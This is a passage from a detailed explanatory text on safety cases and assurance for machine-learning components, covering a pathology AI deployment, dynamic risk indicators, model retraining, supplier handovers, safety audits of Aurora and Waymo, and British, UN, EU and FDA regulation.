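According to Paterson and colleagues, the designers had not identified this hazard. But Jia and colleagues report that the developers' hazard log already contained a general entry for false quantification or grading of cancer, from which the hospital team derived a more specific hazard. The team linked the new entry to the tissue map, which the version approved in the United States lacks, and rated the hazard as unlikely and minor in severity. Jia and colleagues also describe slides from three patients,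 but these show other hazards, such as a map that marked benign tissue as cancer. The team therefore identified the under-annotated map as a hazard by studying how the program fits into the hospital's work.

A better example of a hazard created by deployment arose when the hospital removed patients' identities before sending slides to the program, which made it possible to attach a result to the wrong patient. The hospital's IT specialists responded by generating a unique link for each patient's results. A developer could hardly have analysed this arrangement in advance, because each of the three trusts connected the program to its own systems differently.

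The study also shows that a risk rating can depend on people's habits. In an earlier study without the tissue map, one pathologist changed a correct diagnosis of cancer to benign because the program had marked a benign point on a cancerous slide. In the hospital, the program made a similar error on one slide, but the map showed the actual tumour, which was 0.6 millimetres long. Jia and colleagues rate the severity of a misplaced point as negligible, but say the rating would have to rise if pathologists came to trust the point and stopped searching the rest of the slide.

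That condition belongs in the monitoring plan. Jia and colleagues recommend logging the conclusions of both the program and the pathologist, recording the reasons for any disagreement, and auditing the results regularly. The program also hides its prediction until the pathologist clicks a button, which encourages independent judgement.

The team based its risk ratings on expert judgement because it didn't have enough operational data to calculate how often each hazard occurs. The lowest claims in the published GSN diagram have no evidence attached and are marked as undeveloped. One author worked for Paige, and another did at the time of the study. The case shows how to find hazards in a real workflow, but it doesn't yet show that the controls work.

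### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case connects measurements from operation to the argument, so engineers can see which claims are losing support. According to *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), quantified confidence and structured arguments were both central to this idea from the start. Denney and Pai also calculate how much the risk to the whole system has changed.

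Their example is an aircraft that steers itself along the centre line of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from images, and a conventional controller does the steering. The undesired outcome is that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. Several safeguards reduce this risk. One of them disengages the neural network when its estimates are no longer reliable. The calculation uses illustrative figures and has four steps:

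1. **Set a baseline.** The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability is 24/32 = 0.75.
2. **Choose an indicator.** The safeguard may fail at most twice in ten taxi operations under the same conditions, which include dusk, poor visibility and a wet runway.
3. **Update the estimate.** To free the runway sooner, the operators let the network stay engaged for longer. The safeguard now fails to meet its original requirement in four of ten operations. Adding the six successes to the earlier 24 gives (24 + 6)/(32 + 10) = 0.714.
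4. **Recalculate the risk.** Denney and Pai also raise their estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured, from 5% to 6.7%. The probability that the aircraft leaves the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, and the ratio of the two is about 1.49.

The risk stays in the same broad category, so a team that looked only at categories would see no change. The operators then relax emergency braking as well, and the probability rises to 24 in 100,000, about 15 times the baseline, which violates the approved level of safety. This could happen before any aircraft leaves a runway, and a team that tracks the ratio over time can detect the drift earlier than it would from accident figures.

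The indicator is unreliable, though, because the samples are small. Even if the safeguard still worked exactly 75% of the time, it would fail more than twice in 47% of samples of ten operations, triggering a false alarm. Four or more failures would occur in 22% of samples, so the result in step 3 is only weak evidence that the safeguard has become worse.

Steps 3 and 4 also treat the ten operations differently. If the safeguard succeeded six times, something triggered it ten times, but Denney and Pai count only four occasions when the markings were obscured. If the safeguard was needed only four times, it failed every time, and its estimated reliability would fall to 24/36 = 0.67. If obscured markings triggered it all ten times, their estimated frequency would rise to 9.5% instead of 6.7%. With either correction, the risk would increase by more than 49%. Anyone who uses this method has to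 record how often a safeguard was needed as well as how often it failed.

Denney and Pai built a preliminary version into AdvoCATE, the NASA tool. The prototype imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators, and shows next to the related claims, in green or red, whether each indicator is within its threshold. It uses only average values throughout the risk calculation, so it doesn't show how uncertain the final figure is.

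### Estimates while the vehicle is driving

Denney and Pai update the risk between journeys, which is too slow for a car that drives into fog. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes measures of confidence that a system calculates during operation to inform safety observers. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance include the current surroundings in such an estimate and link it to the safety argument.

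The example is a self-parking car that must not hit a pedestrian while it is moving. Engineers build a fault tree to find the conditions that could contribute to a hazard, and define each condition in measurable units, such as centimetres of rain per hour. These conditions go into a Bayesian network, a model of how some probabilities depend on others. The network also represents doubts about the training data, the machine learning model's robustness and the adequacy of testing. During a journey, sensors supply the current conditions, and the network calculates how likely the object detector is to behave correctly and how uncertain that figure is.

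For the stop-sign vehicle, such an estimate could fall as fog thickens, and the decision software could reduce speed in response. But the estimate covers only the conditions that engineers put into the network, and it is wrong if the fog sensor is wrong.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use decision trees to learn the limits of the ODD from simulator runs. In their example, a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour in dry weather can match one rule that puts it inside the ODD and another that puts it outside. Engineers should check learned limits for contradictions before a vehicle relies on them.

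### The update procedure

When an indicator crosses its threshold, the team may be able to make the case valid again by restricting the system's use. If the team changes the model instead, for example by retraining the detector to recognise a new design of stop sign for roadworks, it needs a procedure for revising the case.

1. **Classify the change.** The team uses the change-scenario test to predict whether the change is local, non-local or architectural. Retraining is usually local, but a new sign design also changes the context, so the hazard analysts have to look at it.
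2. **Find the affected claims.** The team traces every claim that relies on the old model or on the old definition of a stop sign, including claims in other modules.
3. **Decide which evidence carries over.** Evidence remains valid only if it describes something that has not changed.
4. **Re-verify.** The team repeats the tests whose results no longer apply, and compares the two models on the same images.
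5. **Reissue the case.** The team updates the module interface, the contracts, the assumptions log and the indicators, and records why it kept each piece of old evidence.

Most of the judgement goes into step 3. For this change, the decisions might be as follows.

| Evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of the labels on old images | Keep | The images and labels are the same, unless some show the new sign without a label |
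| Camera test report | Keep | The camera has not changed |
| Derivation of SR1 to SR3 | Keep after review | The braking distances are the same, but roadworks may have unusual layouts |
| Results on the verification data | Replace | They describe the old model |
| Robustness proof | Replace | It depends on the old model's weights |
| Timing on the vehicle's computer | Repeat | Even a network of the same size may produce more detections for later software to process |
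| Indicator thresholds | Review | The new model may fail in different conditions |

The update process also needs an argument. In Bloomfield and colleagues' template for adaptation and change, the main claims are that the agreed changes are adequate, that the team implements and deploys them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is adequate. For example, if only half of the fleet installs an update, two versions of the model are on the road, and the safety case has to cover both until the remaining cars install it.

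### Transfer assurance and automated tracing

Picardi and colleagues say that under current practice, a retrained model needs a full assurance assessment and a new safety case. They want the assurance work to be proportionate to the change, and call this approach "transfer assurance". The name refers to transfer learning, in which developers keep some layers of a neural network fixed and retrain the others. Transfer assurance would likewise keep parts of the assurance case fixed and reassess the rest.

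The process has three stages. During initial development, engineers complete AMLAS and derive monitors from the resulting safety case. When a monitor or a developer triggers a change, people assess its impact and choose a joint strategy for retraining and assurance. Developers then retrain the model, and engineers repeat only the AMLAS activities that the change affects. If developers added a new kind of sign, for instance, engineers would have to justify the new images and labels but might not need to reassess the old ones.

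Evidence about the frozen layers is harder to reuse. Suppose the developers retrain the last two layers but leave the early ones, which respond to edges and colours, unchanged. The early layers still produce the same values for a given image, but the last two may now turn those values into a different label. Evidence about the frozen layers therefore can't show that the detector still finds the signs it used to find.

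Picardi and colleagues present a concept and report no test of it. They acknowledge that they have no strategy yet for partially assuring a model that developers train in increments. They also give no guidance on whether to collect more data, divide a class into smaller ones or restrict the system's use when performance is poor. They expect transfer assurance to reduce costs but have not shown that it does.

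Software could automate part of the search for affected claims by following the links in a GSN diagram. It would trace a change in evidence, such as a test report, up to the claims that evidence supports, and a change in context down to everything beneath it. If the model's version number changed, the software would mark the test report, the detector's top goal and every away goal that cites that top goal. If the ODD changed, it could mark nearly the whole module.

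Denney and Pai's work supports such tracing. They outline a formal check that every measurable part of an argument has an indicator and that every indicator has a place in the argument. A tool could use this check to find numerical claims that nobody monitors. The check doesn't yet cover changes to the safeguards, such as replacing one. Denney and Pai expect to automate some revisions to the system and its case, and to create tasks for people to handle the others.

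Tracing can find only recorded dependencies, so it will miss the effect of a new noise filter in the camera if nobody listed the filter in the detector's interface. It will also flag some claims that are still true. Picardi and colleagues do not expect impact assessment to be automatic, because it requires understanding why engineers created each monitor and how the argument works.

### Why an equal score is not enough

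A retrained detector may fail on signs that the old one recognised, even if their average scores are the same. The following invented results come from 10,000 verification frames, each with one stop sign.

| Signs | Frames | Old model's misses | New model's misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In clear view | 9,000 | 270 (3%) | 180 (2%) |
| Partly hidden | 1,000 | 130 (13%) | 220 (22%) |
| All | 10,000 | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) |

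Both models find the sign in 96% of frames. The new one is better on easy signs and much worse on hidden ones.

Even equal scores within each group don't show that the models behave alike. Let *b* be the number of frames in which only the new model misses the sign, and *c* the number in which only the old one does. Then

new misses − old misses = *b* − *c*.

Equal scores imply only that the new model corrected as many errors as it introduced (*b* = *c*). Both counts could be zero, or both could be 250.

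This happens because all the images influence the same parameters. An adjustment that helps the network recognise the new roadworks sign can also change its response to an old sign behind a branch. Training reduces the average loss, which can fall despite a few new errors if the network improves slightly on many other images. Picardi and colleagues point out that developers may not be able to predict how even small changes in the data will affect a model. If developers retrain only on new images, the network may lose much of what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old and new data reduces this risk but doesn't ensure that the network will still get right every image it got right before.

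The rest of the system and the people who use it may also have adapted to the old model's mistakes. Engineers might have tuned the decision software to ignore brief false detections, which would not help if the new model made longer ones. Jia and colleagues want clinicians to learn about new behaviours and failures after an update, because a pathologist who knows when the old version tended to be wrong may check the new one for the wrong errors.

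The team should therefore examine each frame in the *b* group and set a separate limit for each important condition. It can also keep a library of approaches that caused trouble and require each new model to handle them. Developers will eventually learn what is in the library, so this test can supplement fresh verification data but can't replace it.

### Changes agreed with the regulator in advance

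A manufacturer that needs a new approval for every retrained model may leave known faults in place for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of AI-enabled medical devices an alternative called the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes as part of its original application. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again for each one.

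The FDA's current text, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), replaced the December 2024 version that Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* summarises. The 2025 text recommends that a plan contain three parts. The examples show what these parts might look like for a program similar to the one in the prostate-cancer study.

| Part of the plan | Invented example |
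|---|---|
| Description of the planned changes | Retrain the program on slides from additional scanners, with the same outputs and the same intended use |
| Method for developing, validating and implementing them | Test on slides from hospitals that supplied no training data, with separate limits for small tumours and for each scanner |
| Assessment of their impact | Better results on new scanners may come with more false alarms on old ones, so the limits apply to both |

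The plans are available under all three main routes to the US market: 510(k) clearance, for devices similar to one already on sale; De Novo classification, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk; and premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities. An international forum of medical device regulators has also published guidance intended to harmonise such plans for software, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

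A plan of this kind resembles an inter-module contract that covers future versions. The regulator accepts in advance that any model that passes the agreed tests is good enough, so a weakness in those tests applies to every later model. Two weaknesses are easy to overlook:

- **Repeated attempts.** Suppose a test has a 5% chance of passing a model that is just below the required standard. If the developers try ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The plan should limit the number of attempts or make the test stricter after each failure.
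- **Gradual decline.** If each version may miss 0.2 percentage points more tumours than the one before, ten updates can add two percentage points. Each version should therefore also meet a fixed limit based on the version that the regulator first approved.

Pre-agreed changes are harder to define for devices that use generative AI, particularly if another company controls the underlying model. An FDA discussion paper on such devices, published in August 2026, is open for comment until 19 October 2026 and doesn't set policy. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own.

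### Changes that still reopen the whole case

Agreed procedures work best when the purpose, the hazards and the conditions of use stay the same. Some changes affect the argument from the top down, however good the module boundaries are:

- **A wider ODD.** If the vehicle moves to another country, the team has to revisit the design of the signs, the operational profile, the training data and the hazards at junctions.
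- **A different role.** If a system that used to warn a driver starts to control the brakes itself, every requirement that relied on the driver has to become stricter.
- **A new structure.** Merging the detector with the decision software removes the claims that connected their modules.
- **A false shared assumption.** If the map used to count missed signs turns out to omit a tenth of them, every claim based on those counts needs another look.

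If an existing requirement covers a new hazard, the team only has to add an entry to the hazard list and an explanation. If the hazard needs a new safeguard, the team may have to reallocate requirements among several components.

Even a local change can require many new test samples. A team that retrains every month and repeats the full test of all 1,728 combinations of conditions, which takes about 102,000 independent samples, would need more than 1.2 million new samples a year. Updating twice a year would require fewer samples, but the cars could carry known faults for up to six months. The team could instead remove rare and difficult combinations from the ODD. This would reduce the testing needed, but the operator would have to keep the cars off the road in those conditions and show that the vehicle can recognise them.

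## Dividing the work among developers, suppliers, operators and regulators

If tests show that the detector fails in thick fog, its developers can ask for fog to be excluded from the ODD, but only the operator can keep the cars off foggy roads. Every module therefore needs an author, and every assumption needs someone, often in another company, to check that it holds. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group suggests dividing a case into elements with different owners, provided that somebody keeps the elements consistent. In 2021 the group was still preparing its guidance on assurance cases across the supply chain.

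The table shows one possible division for the stop-sign vehicle. The vehicle maker buys the detector, camera and computer from three suppliers and sells the finished cars to a robo-taxi operator.

| Module | Who writes it | Who supplies evidence | Who accepts it | Who watches its assumptions in use | What reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top level | Vehicle maker | Authors of the other modules; vehicle test team | Regulator | Vehicle maker, from the operator's records | A wider ODD, or a lower module that withdraws a claim |
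| Hazard identification | Vehicle maker | Operator; accident investigators | Independent assessor | Operator | A new hazard, such as a stop sign painted on a van |
| Detector | Detector supplier | Its developers and a separate verification team | Vehicle maker | Operator counts missed signs; supplier studies them | Retraining, a new camera or a new sign design |
| Camera | Camera supplier | Its test laboratory | Vehicle maker | Operator, through inspection and cleaning | A new lens, sensor or noise filter |
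| Decision software | Vehicle maker | Simulation and track teams | Independent assessor | Vehicle maker | A new confirmation rule, or longer runs of missed frames |
| Computing platform | Computer supplier | Its timing engineers | Vehicle maker | Vehicle maker, from timing logs | A new processor or operating system |
| Non-interference | Vehicle maker | Integration team | Independent assessor | Vehicle maker | Any newly installed program |
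| Fairness and trade-offs | Vehicle maker and operator | Detector supplier; affected groups | Representatives of those groups | Operator | A new confidence threshold or service area |

The operator usually gets data about a change first but may not know what the data mean. It might log 16 missed signs in a week, and only the detector supplier can find out why. The purchase contracts must therefore require the operator to send its records and the supplier to investigate them within a fixed time. Otherwise the party responsible for the missed-sign indicator never receives the counts.

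More than one party decides whether to accept the case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants the case to inform the decision on the safety concept, the developer's acceptance, the customer's acceptance and the regulator's approval. The detector supplier may accept a module that the vehicle maker rejects because it does not cover the speeds at which the car will travel.

### A component built before its vehicle exists

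Suppliers often develop a component before they know which vehicles will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls this a "safety element out of context". The handover works as follows:

1. The supplier assumes which safety requirements a vehicle maker will place on the component, and what the rest of the vehicle will be like.
2. It develops the component and argues that the component meets those requirements.
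3. It hands over the assumptions together with the component.
4. The vehicle maker compares each assumption with the real vehicle.
5. If an assumption is false, one of the companies changes its product, or they show that the difference does not matter.

Suppose the detector supplier assumed a top speed of 60 kilometres per hour. With the reaction time and gentle braking used earlier, a car needs about 55 metres to stop from that speed, so the supplier tested the detector on signs up to 60 metres away. The vehicle maker wants to drive at 72 kilometres per hour, where stopping takes 77 metres. The maker can't assume that the detector works at that range, because a sign 80 metres away looks three-quarters as wide as one at 60 metres. The maker can limit the car to 60 kilometres per hour near stop signs or pay for tests at longer range.

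A learned component needs more assumptions than a conventional one, because its failure rate depends on the operational profile. A supplier with ten customers can't know all ten profiles, so it should give each vehicle maker separate results for each operating condition. The supplier also can't decide alone that a retrained detector is a local change. The new model may suit nine vehicles but produce consecutive missed detections that the tenth vehicle's decision software can't handle. Customers need to be able to keep the old version while they check the new one.

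ISO 26262 also requires a customer and supplier to record in an agreement who will perform each safety activity and which documents they will exchange. For the detector, this agreement should specify who labels new images, who pays for repeated tests and who can stop an update.

### What a supplier can withhold

A detector supplier may have good reasons to withhold its training images and model weights. The images may show identifiable people or belong to somebody else. A competitor could use the weights to copy the model, and an attacker could use them to design stickers that hide a stop sign from the detector. But each item the supplier withholds prevents the vehicle maker from making some check.

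| Withheld item | Check that the vehicle maker can't make | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | Whether conditions are missing, or test images leaked into training | Counts for each combination of conditions; an assessor inspects a random sample |
| Weights | Whether a robustness proof describes the delivered model | An assessor repeats the proof on the supplier's premises |
| Development log | How many models failed before this one passed | An assessor reads the log and reports the number of attempts |
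| Other customers' incidents | Whether the detector has a known fault | The supplier reports the fault without naming the customer |

The supplier can't reasonably withhold the facts that determine where its claim applies. The vehicle maker needs the model's version, its assumptions, the definition of a correct detection, the results in each condition and the known failures. Without them, the vehicle maker has no basis for relying on the detector's guarantee and would have to base the safety claim on something else, such as a second detector whose evidence it can examine.

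The vehicle maker can run agreed tests without access to the images or the weights. The supplier delivers a fixed model, and the vehicle maker then films new approaches at junctions it chooses. The supplier could not have trained the model on these recordings, because they were made after delivery. But it may have filmed the same junctions earlier, so somebody should compare the locations. The 59 successful approaches calculated earlier would support a claim that the detector reports at least 95% of signs in time. A separate claim about thick fog would need another 59 successful approaches in thick fog.

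A buyer's tests cannot replace all of a supplier's evidence. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework development and tailoring* distinguishes product evidence, such as specifications and test results, from process evidence that people produced those results with enough rigour, review and independence. Aurora develops self-driving trucks, but the distinction also helps a company that buys a detector. The buyer can repeat many of the supplier's tests, but new tests can't show whether the developers had seen the original verification data.

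The buyer's staff or an independent assessor can check process evidence by inspecting the supplier's records under a confidentiality agreement. An assessor's report is useful if it identifies the model's version, what the assessor examined, how they chose that material and which doubts remain. If a certificate contains only the word "passed", the buyer can't tell whether the assessor considered fog, for example.

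### What the standards ask for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the whole product throughout its life. Its third edition appeared in 2023. It lists many topics, including ML, maintenance and suppliers, and developers must address each one or explain why it does not apply. It also requires an independent assessment and indicators that show whether claims remain true in use. But it does not set a minimum level of safety, so a vehicle maker still has to justify a limit such as one missed sign in 5,000.

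ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies more directly to the detector's own module. It covers AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage data sets, test the result and write an assurance argument. It supplements ISO 26262, which concerns faults, and ISO 21448, which concerns systems that are unsafe even without a fault. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues faster than a full standard but must confirm, convert to a full standard or withdraw after a limited period.

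Aviation has no equivalent long-established standard for ML. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on ML in March 2024. In this non-binding guidance, EASA asks for "learning assurance", meaning evidence about data, training and verification, for models that do not learn in service. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have spent several years working on a joint document (ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe). Until a regulator recognises such a document, applicants have to agree with the authority case by case on what evidence is sufficient.

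None of these documents requires authors to use GSN modules. A supplier can follow ISO/PAS 8800 and still deliver an argument that the vehicle maker can't connect to its own, so the purchase contract should specify the module interface as well as the standard.

### The audit of Aurora's safety case

Aurora's driverless trucks carry freight in the southern United States. The service began in 2025, as FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware* confirms by referring in July 2026 to last year's launch. *Third-party audit endorses Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, an article in Today's Trucking, incorrectly puts the launch "earlier this year". According to Edge Case, a safety engineering firm in Pittsburgh, Aurora hired it in the first quarter of 2026 to review the safety case. The audit took three months, and Edge Case announced the result on 25 June 2026.

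Edge Case reviewed the structure of Aurora's whole safety case but only a sample of the claims. It chose the sample itself and had broad access to Aurora's systems and staff. It compared the case with safety elements from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, and with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry body. It found the case "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained".

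The announcement does not give the sample size or list any faults, so outsiders can't judge how much the sample shows. If 47 of a case's 1,000 claims were faulty, a random sample of 60 would miss all 47 about one time in twenty. If the reviewers instead chose the claims that worried them most, they were more likely to find faults, but their result can't be used to estimate how many of the remaining claims are faulty.

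Edge Case also presents the audit as confirmation of the system's "readiness for America's highways", a stronger conclusion than the published findings support. A case can have a sound structure and up-to-date records but still rely on weak tests. The system also hasn't yet driven enough miles to show whether it is ready. FreightWaves reports nearly 440,000 driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Even with no serious crashes, that distance would show with 95% confidence only that the serious crash rate is below about seven per million miles.

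The auditor's independence is also open to question. Chris Urmson, Aurora's chief executive, sits on Edge Case's board of directors. Edge Case disclosed this and says he takes no part in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. That reduces the risk of direct interference, but the auditors still had to judge the work of a client whose chief executive helps oversee their employer. Aurora also chose the auditor. A regulator would have reason to ask for the full report or a second opinion, though neither fact shows that the findings are wrong.

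One of the yardsticks may have a similar weakness. Aurora's *Guiding the industry* says the company helped write AVSC guidance on the lowest-level claims in a safety case, which rest directly on evidence. It is unclear whether Edge Case used that document.

Soon after the audited case, Aurora prepared another for a new truck with new hardware, which it introduced in July 2026. According to FreightWaves, it closed this safety case before launch. Aurora internally requires a closed case before driving without a person behind the wheel. However, its own acceptance was not enough for trucks made by PACCAR and Volvo, which at that time had not fully approved operation without a human observer.

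Waymo, which runs robo-taxis, commissioned a narrower audit from the testing company TÜV SÜD. Waymo (2025) reports that the auditors reviewed its policies for writing and managing a safety case and interviewed staff to check that they followed them. The auditors confirmed that the programme satisfied AVSC guidance and ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2. But that ISO standard sets no requirements for the quality of a case's content, so the audit is much better evidence that Waymo has an orderly process than that any particular claim in its safety case is well supported.

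### Great Britain's rules from approval to withdrawal

Great Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity" at all times. This is the company or person responsible for how the vehicle drives. Mondaq expects it usually to be the vehicle manufacturer or the developer of the driving software. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes the planned stages:

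1. **Type approval.** The Vehicle Certification Agency checks the design against technical rules on safety, security and the environment.
2. **Authorisation.** The same agency decides whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and specifies in which places and circumstances.
3. **Operator licensing.** If nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems.
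4. **In-use regulation.** A regulator monitors the vehicles and can issue compliance notices and fines, or vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Separate inspectors investigate incidents without assigning blame.

For the stop-sign vehicle, the authorised places and circumstances would have to fit inside the ODD in the safety case. The vehicle maker would probably be the self-driving entity, which must keep the car up to the legal standard throughout the car's life and have enough money to pay for software updates. If the detector supplier goes bankrupt after three years, the vehicle maker still needs someone to retrain or replace the detector. A sensible purchase contract would give the maker access to the model and its evidence in that event.

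The self-driving entity and the operator are responsible to the regulator, while a component supplier's duties come mainly from its contracts. According to Mondaq, giving false or misleading safety information can be a criminal offence, with heavier consequences if someone dies or is seriously injured. A company may have a defence if it exercised due diligence, so the vehicle maker has a legal reason to check a supplier's test report before passing it on. Injured people can claim first from the vehicle's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the accident.

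#### The ten draft principles

The government must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when it decides on authorisation. It consulted on a draft from 17 June to 9 September 2026, according to *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The table summarises the ten principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) and lists what each might require of the stop-sign vehicle's case.

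| Draft principle | Evidence for the stop-sign vehicle |
|---|---|
| 1. Obey traffic law and the Highway Code | It stops at permanent and temporary stop signs |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | It brakes smoothly, including after a late detection |
| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | It sees crossing traffic as well as the sign |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather | It slows down in fog and on wet roads |
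| 5. Behave predictably | It does not brake and release repeatedly near a distant sign |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | No group bears a disproportionate increase in risk |
| 7. Interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk | It detects wheelchair users as well as people on foot |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | It obeys a police officer who waves it past the sign |
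| 9. Drive itself only within its limits | It recognises fog that is too thick for the detector |
| 10. Suit the territory where it operates | Its training images show British signs in British positions |

Going through the list shows that no module described so far covers a police officer's hand signals, so the vehicle maker would need a new requirement and probably another ML component. A reviewer applying the tenth principle would also question a detector trained on German roads.

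The draft sets the standard at the level of a "careful and competent" human driver. This is a higher standard than the average driver meets, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents favoured this standard and 39% opposed it. The Department for Transport decided against a numerical target, such as a percentage reduction in collisions. British deployments are too small to give statistically significant results soon, and collision data can be collected only once the vehicles are on the road.

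Judging behaviour is more practical at authorisation, since examiners can watch a car on a test route. But a car that misses one stop sign in a hundred would still stop at all 20 signs on a route about 82% of the time. The vehicle maker also still needs numerical requirements for its components, and the draft does not specify how many signs a careful and competent driver would be allowed to miss.

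#### What remains unsettled

As of early October 2026, the principles were still a draft. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* explains that the Department for Transport must analyse the responses and Parliament must approve the final text. techUK, a trade association, supports the standard and the use of behaviours rather than numbers, but wants more guidance. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne, of the law firm Stewarts, criticise the draft for leaving out cyber resilience, data collection and monitoring. They also find the duty to "be considerate around" vulnerable people weaker than the standard it should serve. The department plans to deal with cyber security elsewhere in the rules, and techUK has asked it to publish a map showing where it will address each public concern.

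Several questions that affect modular cases are also open. In its call for evidence, the Department for Transport asked what evidence an application should contain, whether evidence from type approval could be reused, and when a software change should require a new authorisation. If every retrained detector needed a new authorisation, a well-chosen module boundary would save engineering work but little waiting time. The government could instead agree on permitted changes in advance, as the FDA does through predetermined change control plans for medical devices.

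The next consultation should cover more detail. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) expected it imminently in late September, while techUK expects it around the turn of the year. The government aims to have the full framework in place in 2027, according to Mondaq's *A Guide For Businesses Considering Self-driving Fleets*.

Robo-taxis have a separate, faster route. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced that the government had laid regulations for permits before Parliament on 23 April 2026. Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026) reports that applications have since opened, that local transport authorities must consent, and that the government expects the first journeys later in 2026. The stop-sign vehicle could therefore carry passengers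 under a permit before the final rules for authorisation are settled.

### The UN regulation and the EU AI Act

The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which takes effect in January 2027, concentrates duties on the manufacturer. According to the Department for Transport, the manufacturer needs a safety management system that includes monitoring vehicles in service and reporting on them. Authorities will evaluate the manufacturer's test methods and safety case. A component supplier contributes to that case through its contract with the manufacturer. For the stop-sign vehicle, the manufacturer would have to obtain enough of the detector's evidence to defend the whole argument to an approval authority.

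The EU AI Act of 2024 distributes duties more widely. The provider of a high-risk AI system must manage risks, govern data, keep technical documentation and monitor the system after sale. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the instructions, provide human oversight and keep the logs it controls. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider and take over the provider's duties. Suppliers of components must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs, although the Act protects trade secrets and exempts many free and open-source components. The requirement for a written agreement in effect makes the kind of handover that ISO 26262 describes a legal duty.

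Most of these duties do not apply directly to the stop-sign vehicle. Cars fall under separate EU type-approval law, but the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The duties apply more directly to, for example, a company that sells software for shortlisting job applicants. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

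### Approval, fixed tests and self-certification

Two UN rules on returning control to a driver illustrate the trade-off a regulator makes by asking for a safety case instead of setting a fixed limit. The Department for Transport explains that UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, gives the driver at least 10 seconds to take over. The draft of the new UN regulation set no minimum and required the manufacturer to justify a period in its safety case.

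An inspector can check the 10-second rule with a stopwatch, and it applies equally to every manufacturer. But a car at 72 kilometres per hour covers 200 metres in that time, and the right period may differ between an empty road and a busy junction, or between someone watching the road and someone reading. A safety case can account for those differences, but the regulator then needs staff who can judge the quality of the manufacturer's experiments on drivers, and the manufacturer knows far more about those experiments than they do.

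Fixed tests are particularly weak for ML components because developers can train on them. If every detector must recognise the same 100 published scenes, every detector soon will, even if it performs badly on other scenes. The regulator can keep the scenes secret and replace them regularly, which costs money but is probably cheaper than having experts review every argument. With fixed tests, the regulator can also catch a car that doesn't stop, even when its assurance case is persuasive.

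Under self-certification, the manufacturer decides that its product complies, and the authorities intervene afterwards if they find a defect. As a result, new products reach the road quickly and regulators need fewer specialists. The United States uses self-certification for vehicles, but Beuse and Lieu (2023) point out in *Assurance Through Safety Cases* that no federal standard set performance requirements for automated driving systems, so developers had no specific threshold to certify against. NHTSA encourages developers to publish a voluntary self-assessment covering 12 safety elements, as Aurora (2025) did. An audit can make self-certification more credible if the auditor has no ties to the developer and publishes enough detail for others to check.

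No good comparison shows which approach leads to fewer crashes. Civil aircraft have an excellent record without safety cases, and the Nimrod caught fire despite having one. For the stop-sign vehicle, regulators could reasonably use fixed tests where the right behaviour is clear, such as stopping at an unobstructed sign in daylight, and ask for a safety case for what no test route can cover, such as rare fog or the next retrained model. Britain's plan combines type approval with authorisation and later monitoring, so it could include both. The approval agency would need enough specialists to challenge the manufacturer's argument and the power to see evidence that suppliers keep from their customers.
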